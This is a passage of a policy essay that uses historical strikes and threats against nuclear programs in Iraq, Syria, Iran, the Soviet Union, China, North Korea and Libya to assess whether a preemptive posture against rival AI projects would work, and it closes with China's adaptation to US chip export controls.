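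Jafar estimated that Iraq's covert program would have taken 12 or 13 years to produce a bomb, from 1981 to 1993 or 1994. The raid therefore delayed Iraq only if Iraq would have had a bomb sooner without the raid. Tamsett thought it would have, but he put the reactor's output at 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate. Reiter doubts it, partly because Iraqi scientists had still not solved the problems of designing a weapon by 1991, and they would have faced most of those problems with plutonium too.

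Pollack's narrower claim is harder to dismiss, because Iraq had no bomb in 1991. But Iraq's invasion of Kuwait led to the war and inspections that ended the program. Fields thinks that without the invasion, Iraq could well have had a nuclear weapon capability by the mid-to-late 1990s. Any time Israel gained was valuable largely because Saddam made an unrelated mistake before that time ran out. A leading AI project that gained a year by attacking a rival would similarly need something useful to happen in that year, such as an agreement or an advance in safety research.

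The loss of visibility is the least disputed effect. An air raid had destroyed a reactor that inspectors could visit, and a hidden program replaced it. American aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear sites heavily during the 1991 Gulf War, but Fuhrmann notes that some facilities escaped damage partly because the United States didn't know that they existed or where they were. UN inspectors found and dismantled the program after the war.

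### Syria's reactor

Syria, by contrast, never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed at al-Kibar in September 2007. Syria had been building it with North Korean help, and it was not yet operating. After the attack, Syria bulldozed the remains.

Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, has written that neither Iraq nor Syria fully resumed its program after an Israeli strike. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* objects that this ignores what Iraq did in the 1980s, citing Reiter, Betts and Braut-Hegghammer. Yadlin's claim holds up for Syria, which is a counterexample to the idea that an attacked state will always try harder.

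Syria may have been unable to put more effort into its nuclear program after the attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, note that Iraq and Syria had both concentrated their facilities in one place and depended on foreign suppliers. An attack can frighten suppliers away, as when France declined to rebuild Osirak. Iraq had oil money and thousands of people to put into a new program. Syria had far less of both, and from 2011 a civil war gave its government more urgent problems.

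Israel's silence may also have helped. It did not publicly acknowledge the strike until 2018, and few foreign leaders condemned it, so Syria's government could avoid a public humiliation that might have pushed it to respond. If this silence mattered, the case supports quiet action more than a declared posture. But it is a single case, and Syria's poverty explains the outcome about as well.

Even this strike reduced visibility. Fuhrmann interprets the bulldozing as an apparent effort to keep the IAEA from learning more about the plant.

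### Sabotage and enrichment in Iran

Iran's nuclear program was first sabotaged covertly and later bombed openly, much the same escalation that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe for AI. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It had destroyed perhaps a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

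A 2015 agreement capped Iranian enrichment at 3.67%, a level suited to power reactors. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although the IAEA was certifying that Iran complied, and Iran started to exceed the cap a year later. In July 2020, an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz. That November, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist. Iran's parliament responded with a law that ordered enrichment to 20% and restricted inspections unless other countries lifted sanctions. Another act of sabotage damaged centrifuges at Natanz in April 2021, and within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, and going from 60% to 90% takes little work.

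The American withdrawal and the sanctions that followed gave Iran reasons to expand its program apart from sabotage. But sabotage probably influenced at least the timing of the move to 60% enrichment, which came soon after the April attack and which Iran's president openly presented as a reply. Judged by the number of broken centrifuges, the sabotage would have counted as a success, even though Iran had moved closer to weapons-grade material.

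Outside monitoring of the program also began to decline at this stage. The IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Since then, the agency has been unable to determine how many centrifuges Iran has.

### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on June 22. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time.

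The bombing greatly delayed Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but Iran already had a stockpile. The IAEA estimates that the stockpile included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on the day the bombing started. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, or about 98%. They have been unable to verify any of it since the attack, and the agency can no longer give the stockpile's size or location.

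The bombing also prevented an inspection. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the war began that day. According to a confidential IAEA report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

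Efforts to restore inspectors' access to Iran's nuclear sites have repeatedly broken down. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, then agreed to inspection procedures in September. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November, inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the war had not damaged. Iran ended the September agreement on November 20, the day the agency's board passed a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of its 20% and 60% uranium. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied by referring to its earlier refusal.

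On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* noted that the next IAEA reports differed very little from those written just before this second war. The new bombing had not helped locate the missing uranium.

In June 2026, the US said Iran had agreed to let IAEA inspectors return, according to Agence France-Presse's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026). Two days later, Yamaguchi and Gambrell's *Iranian diplomat says nuclear site inspections will only come after final deal* (2026) reported the diplomat's statement that inspectors could visit the bombed sites only after a final deal. As of late November, inspectors had not returned to those sites, and in the latest quarter the agency had inspected only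 the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Iran's security chief was also refusing to send the enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling inspections and say that nothing technical prevents them. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran's envoy argued that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to state-run Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

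Iran has an interest in making this argument, and it was concealing nuclear work long before June 2025. In 2009 it disclosed a secret enrichment plant near Qom. The day before the bombing started, the IAEA's board found that Iran had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. The attacks turned a partial loss of information about Iran's program into a nearly complete one.

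Iran's argument also fits Schelling's point about assurances. If Iran opened its sites, a potential attacker would learn where the surviving uranium is, and Iran has no believable promise that the attacker would then leave it alone. Iran has complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and has asked the agency to keep its findings confidential.

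The effect on Iran's resolve is much less certain. The IAEA measures material and access, not intentions. Iran says it will fully resume its obligations under the inspection agreement when conditions permit. Fields sees a parallel with Iraq, where an attack made a deterrent more attractive. CNAS's *What's Making Some Countries Daydream About Nukes Again?* (2025) said Iran might give in, but that the United States might also have brought about what it was trying to prevent. The loss of inspections makes any secret Iranian weapons effort harder to discover.

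The attacks on Iran's nuclear program support Hendrycks and Khoja's view that states will attack a project they fear and can set it back. But under MAIM, rivals also need inspections to know when to stop attacking, and the attacks on Iran have ended most inspections there.

### Statistics on attacks against nuclear facilities

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) assembled all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack when they expected the other side to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. A history of violent conflict between the two states strongly increased the likelihood of an attack, an effect significant at the 1% level. In 2020, other researchers reproduced this result from the original data and code.

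Their work on consequences covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because they often missed or the attacker didn't know where the important targets were. In the Second World War, for example, the Allies repeatedly attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material Germany needed for its reactor research. A bombing raid in November 1943 set back production by only a few months.

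Fuhrmann and Kreps count two peacetime strikes in this period, on Iraq and Syria. An average of two cases is very weak evidence, especially when experts still disagree about whether one of the strikes caused any delay.

Attackers are also more willing to strike a program that has a single weak point they can reach, so past attacks probably caused more delay than an attack on a typical program would. Every non-nuclear state on Fuhrmann's list of targets was undemocratic, and most had fought the attacker. Governments like these might have pursued a bomb harder even if nobody had attacked them, so it is difficult to attribute their later efforts to the attack.

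The attacks that delayed a nuclear program came well before the target was close to a bomb, when a strike is hardest to justify under international law. An AI leader would face the same problem, because a rival's young project may still be at one exposed site, but there would be little proof that it is dangerous.

The three effects also develop at different speeds. Delay starts immediately and shrinks as the target rebuilds. Stronger resolve takes longer to matter, because new staff need training and new plants take years to build. Visibility can disappear suddenly and, as in Iran, is hard to recover. Threats work poorly against programs that are easy to hide, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, so an attack that drives a program underground could weaken all the attacker's later threats.

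Matthew Kroenig, an American strategist quoted in The Hill's *Trump’s bombs won’t solve the nuclear proliferation problem*, argues that bombing Iran warns other governments against starting their own weapons programs. Any such deterrence would not appear in the record of the targets themselves. CNAS replies that most of the countries that might now build nuclear weapons are American allies and partners. They are unlikely to fear an American air raid, but they may notice that states without nuclear weapons get bombed.

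### Where the comparison with AI fails

Enriched uranium is rare, heavy and slow to make, and an attack can destroy or bury it. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy to another site before an attack. The code and skills behind it also spread easily, through publications and people who change jobs. The IAEA can't account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium in a country it inspected for decades, and finding every copy of a model would be harder.

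Chips are the closest equivalent to centrifuges, because developers need them in large numbers and only a few factories make the most advanced ones. But chips are ordinary commercial goods. A developer can spread them over many buildings, rent them abroad or use them for other work. Iraq, by contrast, had no substitute for the Osirak reactor and spent the rest of the decade trying to replace it.

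The nuclear targets were also much weaker than the states that attacked them. Iraq could not retaliate in kind for the Osirak raid, and Iran's retaliation did not prevent a second campaign. China has nuclear weapons, a large industrial economy and cyber forces that could damage American AI. Its AI developers are also far beyond the equivalent of one unfinished reactor. A state that is mastering every step of the nuclear process already knows how to rebuild, and the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, suggests that attacking such a state may have very different results from attacking a state's early research reactor.

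Some differences make suppression look more useful in AI. Iraq's larger program needed more than a decade to approach a bomb, while a lead in AI may last only months. A six-month delay would have meant little to Israel in 1981, but it could matter a great deal to a leading AI project close to an important capability. The follower's new money and recruits might also arrive too late to help.

The nuclear cases provide almost no evidence about *c*, the time the leader loses. Israel and the United States were not racing to build their first bomb when they attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran, so diverting pilots, spies and engineers to suppression did not delay such an effort. An AI leader would still be trying to finish its own system, and its data centers would be exposed to the follower's response.

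## Nuclear programs that were threatened but not attacked

The attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran can't show the effect of a threat alone. The Soviet Union, China, North Korea and Libya all ran nuclear programs under some kind of threat, but nobody bombed those programs. If the governments knew of the threat and changed their plans because of it, these cases are closer to a declared preemptive posture in AI.

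### The Soviet Union under the American monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. The Soviet Union started its own small program in 1943 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, and Soviet spies were reporting on the American one. When President Truman told Joseph Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin already knew about it.

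Hiroshima raised the priority of the Soviet nuclear program, and the Soviet Union both sped it up and hid it. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin put the program under a special committee led by his security chief, Lavrenty Beria. *Stalin i bomba* (Holloway 1997), the Russian edition of a standard history, describes how Stalin pushed the program forward from then on. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a large scale and not to look for cheaper methods. Hundreds of thousands of people, many of them prisoners, mined uranium and built cities that appeared on no public map.

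American talk of preventive war probably had little effect on the Soviet bomb program. Stalin was reacting to the American bomb and its use on Japan, which would have alarmed him whatever American officials said. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. But Truman never adopted the idea, and the United States had only nine bombs in the middle of that year. The best-known public call for preventive war came in August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, when the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested starting a war to secure peace. The White House disowned the speech.

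The American lead was shorter than most officials expected. Groves had spoken of up to 20 years. In October 1946, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. On September 20, 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date, although the Soviets had tested a bomb on August 29. The lead between the two countries' first tests was just over four years, about half of what the CIA's date implied. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, had made a much closer prediction of three or four years in 1944.

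Urgency was only one reason for the error. Groves had counted on a shortage of uranium, and the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's best ore. But the Soviets found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in occupied Germany, then opened mines in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Spies also gave them the design of the American plutonium bomb, which they copied for their first bomb. By a common estimate, espionage saved them a year or two. Nobody can say how many months Stalin's crash effort saved, and after Hiroshima he would almost certainly have wanted a bomb even if relations with Washington had been good.

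The United States offered an alternative in 1946, the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled atomic energy everywhere and the Americans would have given up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. If they had accepted the plan, they would have opened their territory to inspection and stopped their program while the Americans still had both the weapons and the knowledge to make more. A trailing AI project would face the same commitment problem if it halted before the leader did.

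### China's decision to build a bomb

American threats influenced China more directly, although Chinese interest in the bomb predated them. Mao Zedong called the bomb a "paper tiger" in August 1946. But Shen and Xia (2012) report in *Between Aid and Restriction* that his party's secret service then began recruiting overseas Chinese scientists, especially in rocketry and nuclear energy. Washington hinted at using nuclear weapons against China during the Korean War.

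In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), Burr and Richelson date Mao's decision to build nuclear weapons to January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. Mao also thought that even a few weapons would raise China's prestige. President Eisenhower made his bluntest public threat two months later, when he said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons like bullets, so the threat can only have confirmed Mao's decision. A second crisis in 1958 and the arrival of American nuclear weapons on Taiwan also confirmed it. According to The Star's *How China used a 'paper tiger'* (2024), Mao told colleagues in 1956 that China could not do without the bomb if it did not want to be bullied.

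These threats concerned war over Korea or Taiwan, and China could not have escaped them by giving up nuclear research. They are good evidence that threats can make a government want a weapon, but weaker evidence about how governments respond to threats against the weapons program itself.

China's next setback came from its ally, the Soviet Union, which had agreed in 1957 to help with nuclear weapons but refused in 1959 to deliver a promised model bomb. By August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home. Many Chinese projects stalled for lack of equipment or designs. Some Chinese leaders wanted to suspend the program during the famine of those years, but Mao sided with those who wanted to continue. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal may have slowed China considerably without weakening Mao's determination, and may even have strengthened it. These two effects are *d* and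 *a* in the earlier formula, and here *d* may well have been larger.

The Soviets knew where every Chinese nuclear site was because they had helped to build them. According to the Nuclear Museum, China feared an attack on those sites after the Sino-Soviet split and ordered a new, secret facility built. A trailing project that hides its work may therefore be reacting to what a rival already knows about it.

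### The strike that Washington considered

By 1963, the United States was considering attacking China's nuclear program. In January, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Over the next year, officials studied air raids, sabotage and a commando drop from Taiwan. They also sounded out Moscow about acting together, but the Soviets weren't interested.

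Most of this was secret, but Beijing could read some of it in the newspapers. On August 1, 1963, Kennedy told reporters that he wanted to take steps to make a Chinese nuclear force less likely. That autumn the columnist Stewart Alsop, who had access to Kennedy and his advisers, wrote that they had agreed in principle to stop China by whatever means. By August 1964, according to The Star, Chinese intelligence was reporting that the Americans, or even the Soviets, might be considering action against China's nuclear facilities.

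China's leaders then had to decide when to test their first bomb. In *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated September 21, China's premier set out three options. China could test that autumn, test in April or May 1965, or delay for strategic reasons until it had built a second set of bases and was producing missiles and warheads. The last option would have kept the program quieter for longer. Mao chose to test that autumn, reasoning that the bomb was meant to scare people and so China should set it off early.

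The threat may therefore have brought the test forward by about six months. It brought the bomb's completion forward by much less, if at all, because workers had already assembled the device on August 19 to check its design. Fear of attack gave China a reason to reveal a finished weapon sooner. A threatened follower in AI might likewise announce or deploy a new system as soon as it worked, to try to deter an attack, instead of continuing to test it in private.

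China also took precautions before its first nuclear test. Only eight people were to know the date, and in code, officials called the bomb "Miss Qiu" and the test tower her dressing table, according to *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, ThePrint's extract from a history of Chinese strategy. In *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al* (1964), written five days before the test, the premier asked the army's general staff to oversee air defense and had another official supervise secrecy and the moving of documents, equipment and instruments.

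Washington had meanwhile decided against a strike. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in April 1964 that an attack would delay the program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with better air defenses, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson also warned that the United States might not have found all the targets. American analysts wrongly assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium, and they watched a supposed reactor at Baotou. The uranium plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson thought China might never complete, was already producing bomb-grade material. In late August the CIA predicted that China would not test until after the end of the year, but China tested on October 16.

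American officials also argued over whether to threaten China publicly. In September 1964 William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state and McGeorge's brother, suggested that the secretary of state could hint at preventive action in a speech. Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil an attack, stir fears of war abroad and give Beijing a justification for its program. Eleven days later, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers ruled out an unprovoked strike by the United States alone.

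The planner saw China as a cautious state that wanted the bomb mainly to deter attack, and Burr and Richelson judge that this view proved far more accurate than Kennedy's fears. The case for preventive action rested on a poor forecast, as it had in Germany in 1914.

### Moving an economy into the mountains

China's Third Front was the largest dispersal in any of these cases. In April 1964 the general staff reported that most of the country's industry was in 14 big coastal cities, exposed to air raids or a nuclear attack. Mao proposed building a second industrial base in the mountains of the interior. According to Meyskens's *Mao's Third Front*, the project employed roughly 15 million workers and cost 20.5 billion yuan, more than China had spent on its first five-year plan and the Great Leap Forward combined. The government moved nearly 400 state enterprises inland and ordered factories hidden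 in the mountains. Meyskens said in an interview that central China received nearly 40% of all national construction investment between 1964 and 1980 (reported by Galway in *From Mao's Third Front to Xi's Belt and Road Initiative*).

The American threat shifted a debate inside the Chinese government. Deng Xiaoping and other senior planners preferred to keep investing in farming, consumer goods and the coast, and at first they gave Mao only partial support. They gave him full support in August 1964, after a reported naval clash in the Gulf of Tonkin led Congress to authorize war in Vietnam. Meyskens argues that Mao used international tension to overcome his colleagues' resistance, when he also suspected them of moving toward Soviet-style policies. American escalation thus helped the faction that already wanted a militarized economy. An American threat against Chinese AI could similarly help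 officials in Beijing who already want a crash program, even if most of their colleagues would rather spend the money elsewhere.

The Third Front was a response to the danger of general war more than to any threat against nuclear sites, but it is still useful for the argument about cost. The earlier formula counts dispersal mostly as a delay to the follower's project. But soon after the 1964 test, China's leaders planned to drop a bomb from an aircraft in 1965, put a nuclear warhead on a missile in 1966 and test a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and met all three dates. Consumers and coastal cities paid for much of the relocation. A government that cares enough about one project can protect it from the cost of hiding everything else, so the leader gains less time than the follower's total cost suggests.

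### The Soviet threats of 1969

China faced a more explicit threat after it had the bomb. On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) says that Mao meant the attack to deter Soviet aggression, but Moscow took it as proof of Chinese hostility. The Soviets then offered border talks while hinting that they might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear facilities.

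Beijing ignored Moscow's hints for months. Moscow was also asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike, and the National Security Archive has published an American record of a KGB officer asking a US official. On August 27, the director of the CIA told the press about these inquiries. China took the danger much more seriously after that, and when Moscow proposed talks again a few weeks later, Beijing accepted. China found the private inquiries, once a third country had revealed them, more convincing than Moscow's open threats.

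Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence, but it was a limited one. The Soviets wanted China to negotiate, which China could do without giving up territory or weapons. The agreement did not reassure Chinese leaders, who began to suspect that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October Mao and the central leadership had left Beijing, and on October 18 China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. The lack of the assurance Schelling described would explain much of this, because China had done what Moscow asked and still had no reason to think itself safe. Whether the Soviets ever intended to attack remains uncertain.

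### North Korea after 2002

North Korea reacted differently to two periods of American pressure. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, which could make plutonium for weapons. The crisis ended in a deal called the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium program under inspection, and the United States promised fuel oil, two power reactors and a formal assurance against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons.

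The freeze lasted eight years, but in the late 1990s North Korea began cheating in another way, by secretly acquiring uranium enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. This work started well before the Bush administration's doctrine of preemption, so the doctrine can't have caused it.

In January 2002, President George W. Bush named North Korea, Iraq and Iran as part of an "axis of evil". In March, newspapers published parts of a review of American nuclear policy that listed North Korea as a possible target. The Bush administration published its doctrine of preemption in September. In October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and in November the United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and extracted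 plutonium from about 8,000 stored fuel rods. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

North Korea's leaders certainly knew of the threat. In April 2003 their government announced that the invasion of Iraq had shown that accepting inspections invites war and that only a powerful military deterrent prevents it. That explanation suited the government, and the loss of the oil and the exposure of the enrichment work would have strained the deal under any American doctrine. But the doctrine gave North Korea a reason to restart its reactor when it was least likely to be attacked for doing so, because the American army was busy in Iraq and North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul, the South Korean capital.

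American assurances did not stop North Korea's nuclear program either. Bush said in February 2002 that the United States had no intention of invading, and Washington repeated the pledge in a joint statement in September 2005. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb 13 months later. It may have distrusted the pledges because the United States had named it as an enemy alongside Iraq and Iran and then invaded Iraq, or it may have already decided to keep its weapons, and the evidence fits both explanations.

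The United States also lost track of the program. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon and told them it held 2,000 centrifuges. The plant's size and modernity astonished them.

### Libya's bargain and its aftermath

Libya is the best case for coercion. Muammar Gaddafi had wanted nuclear weapons since the 1970s, and in the 1990s his government started buying centrifuges from Khan's network. In March 2003, as American forces prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan intelligence contacted Britain about giving up its weapons programs. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On December 19, Libya announced that it would dismantle the programs and admit inspectors, and by the end of January American aircraft had flown nuclear equipment to Tennessee.

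Supporters of the Iraq war credited the invasion with Libya's decision to give up its nuclear program. The timing partly supports them, because the fall of Saddam Hussein's government made American threats believable. But Libya had been trying for years to escape the sanctions imposed after the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In 1999 it surrendered two suspects and opened secret talks with the Clinton administration. It was still importing centrifuge parts while it negotiated in 2003, which suggests that Gaddafi had not made up his mind until the seizure of a ship carrying such parts exposed him.

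Libya gave up little in the bargain, since its engineers had only a few centrifuges running and much of the equipment was still in crates. It also had a way out as well as a threat. In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004, and Bush publicly promised better relations to leaders who gave up such weapons.

In March 2011, American, British and French forces attacked Gaddafi's army to stop it from crushing a rebellion, and in October rebels killed him. Disarmament had not caused the intervention, and Libya might well have had no working bomb by then even if it had kept trying to build one. But within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 bargain as a trick to disarm Libya before invading it.

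North Korea had already tested two bombs before Gaddafi fell in 2011, so his fall did not start its program, but it did make later offers less persuasive. When John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed in 2018 that North Korea follow the "Libya model", its government responded furiously. The governments that attacked Libya in 2011 had different leaders from those that made the deal in 2003, which illustrates Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors. An assurance to a follower in AI would also have to hold after the officials who gave it were replaced.

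### When threatened governments gave way

The terms on offer differed a great deal from case to case.

| Case | What the government had to give up | What it could expect in return | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1946 | Its own bomb program | American disarmament later, after controls were working | Sped up and hid |
| China, 1963–64 | Its own bomb program | No offer | Tested early |
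| China, 1969 | Its refusal to negotiate | Border talks | Negotiated, but prepared for an attack |
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production | Fuel, reactors and a security pledge | Froze plutonium, later enriched uranium in secret |
| North Korea, 2002–03 | All its nuclear work | Vague promises of better relations | Expelled inspectors and built a bomb |
| Libya, 2003 | A struggling program | An end to sanctions and isolation | Gave up the program |

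Governments complied with threats when the demand was narrow or easy to meet and they got something in return. They defied threats when complying would have meant giving up a weapon they valued while the other side remained unrestricted. In 1963 American military chiefs listed trade, food aid and membership of international organizations as possible inducements for China, but Burr and Richelson record no such offer to Beijing.

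The comparisons within China and within North Korea are the most useful, because the country and its type of government stayed roughly the same. Mao defied one threat and partly yielded to another five years later. North Korea accepted a freeze under one set of terms and abandoned it after those terms broke down. Either change is hard to explain by a government's character alone, for example by claiming that aggressive regimes respond only to force.

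The target's strength also mattered, and these cases can't separate its effect from that of the terms offered. Libya got the best offer, but it was also weak, isolated and years from a bomb. China in 1964 and North Korea in 2003 were close to success, and North Korea could badly hurt an American ally if attacked. RAND expected a declared doctrine to intimidate weak states more easily than strong ones. Libya fits that prediction, but North Korea, which was also poor and isolated, fits only if its artillery counts as strength.

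Except in Libya and during the North Korean freeze, these threats did not obviously delay the leader's rivals. They did not necessarily shorten its lead either, since the Soviet Union and China would probably have built bombs anyway. North Korea's program accelerated most clearly, going from a frozen plutonium program to a nuclear test in less than four years. For a leading AI project, the result would depend heavily on what it demanded. Asking China to accept inspections before automating its AI research would resemble the Soviet demand for talks in 1969, though China would have to give up more. Asking it to stop developing advanced AI while American companies continued would repeat the terms that China faced in 1964.

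## How China has responded to American pressure on its AI

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow Chinese AI by denying China the chips used to train the largest models. China's response is the only direct evidence of how a follower in AI reacts to pressure from the leader. But withholding chips is different from threatening to destroy data centers, so this evidence bears on only part of the argument that a preemptive posture backfires.

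Export controls also differ from the coercive threats Schelling described, because China mostly had no way to end them by complying. Beijing could not get the best chips back by promising to build weaker AI. Its response can therefore show whether pressure leads a follower to spend more, work more efficiently or conceal its purchases. It is weaker evidence about whether a follower would disperse and harden its facilities, since those steps protect against attack but don't ease a chip shortage.

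### Four years of chip controls

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the US controls chip exports mainly to limit China's AI. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors, and experts expect training runs to use millions by 2030. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. Washington has tightened the rules in stages, and Nvidia or Beijing has usually adjusted within months.

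| Date | American step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales to China of the best AI chips and of advanced chipmaking tools | Nvidia designs restricted versions for China, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricts the fast memory that AI chips need | China bans exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which electronics makers use |
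| April–July 2025 | Blocks the H20, then agrees to allow it again | Chinese regulators question Nvidia about security risks and discourage purchases |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote use of American chips in other countries | Trump and Xi hold a friendly meeting three days later |

The last step closed a large gap that had let Chinese companies rent time in Malaysia on chips they could not import. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), foreign data centers that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their users. Chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, require extra licensing.

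Washington has not applied this pressure steadily. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. In November 2026 he suggested that his commerce secretary might have tried to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing by delaying restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China. Any estimate of the controls' effect has to account for these reversals.

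### How China adapted

China has put a lot of state money into its own chip industry. In May 2024 it set up its third national semiconductor fund, with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. That was nearly 70% more than the second fund, set up in 2019, which was itself almost 50% larger than the first, from 2014. The controls may have sped up this policy, but they didn't start it. American pressure may also explain some of the growth between the first two funds, since Washington began cutting off the Chinese technology company Huawei from American suppliers in May 2019.

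Huawei now designs China's leading AI chips, but the controls on chipmaking tools limit how many it can get made. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Analysts estimate that Nvidia sold China about a million H20s in 2024.

The shortage of computing power also changed how Chinese engineers work. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of the restricted H800 chips, which exchange data more slowly than the originals. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage this traffic. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes similar efforts across China's AI industry to work around the shortage, in hardware, open models and data.

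DeepSeek's efficiency is the best evidence that pressure can help a follower, but it has limits. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers, who had far more chips, could use them too.

Chinese buyers have also evaded American chip controls. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a processor made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that American rules barred from supplying Huawei.

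Smuggling is the Chinese response that is easiest to attribute to the controls, because nobody smuggles goods that they can buy legally. It also leaves the leader with worse information, since chips are among the few parts of an AI project that outsiders can count, and smuggled chips are much harder to count than those Nvidia sold openly. Threats work poorly when arming is hard to detect, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, so export controls may weaken any later threat to attack, even though the controls are not such a threat themselves.

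The Chinese authorities also began restricting AI researchers' travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that the Americans might detain them as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request in 2018. Other outlets reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. But these reports came more than two years after the first controls and just after DeepSeek's R1 had drawn worldwide attention. Beijing may have been guarding newly valuable secrets, which it would have done without American pressure.

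China's many data centers in its western provinces, far from the coast, are also weak evidence that it is dispersing its computing for protection, as it did with industry in the Third Front. The government announced the program to build them, called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", in February 2022, eight months before the first chip controls, and justified it mainly by the west's cheaper land and electricity.

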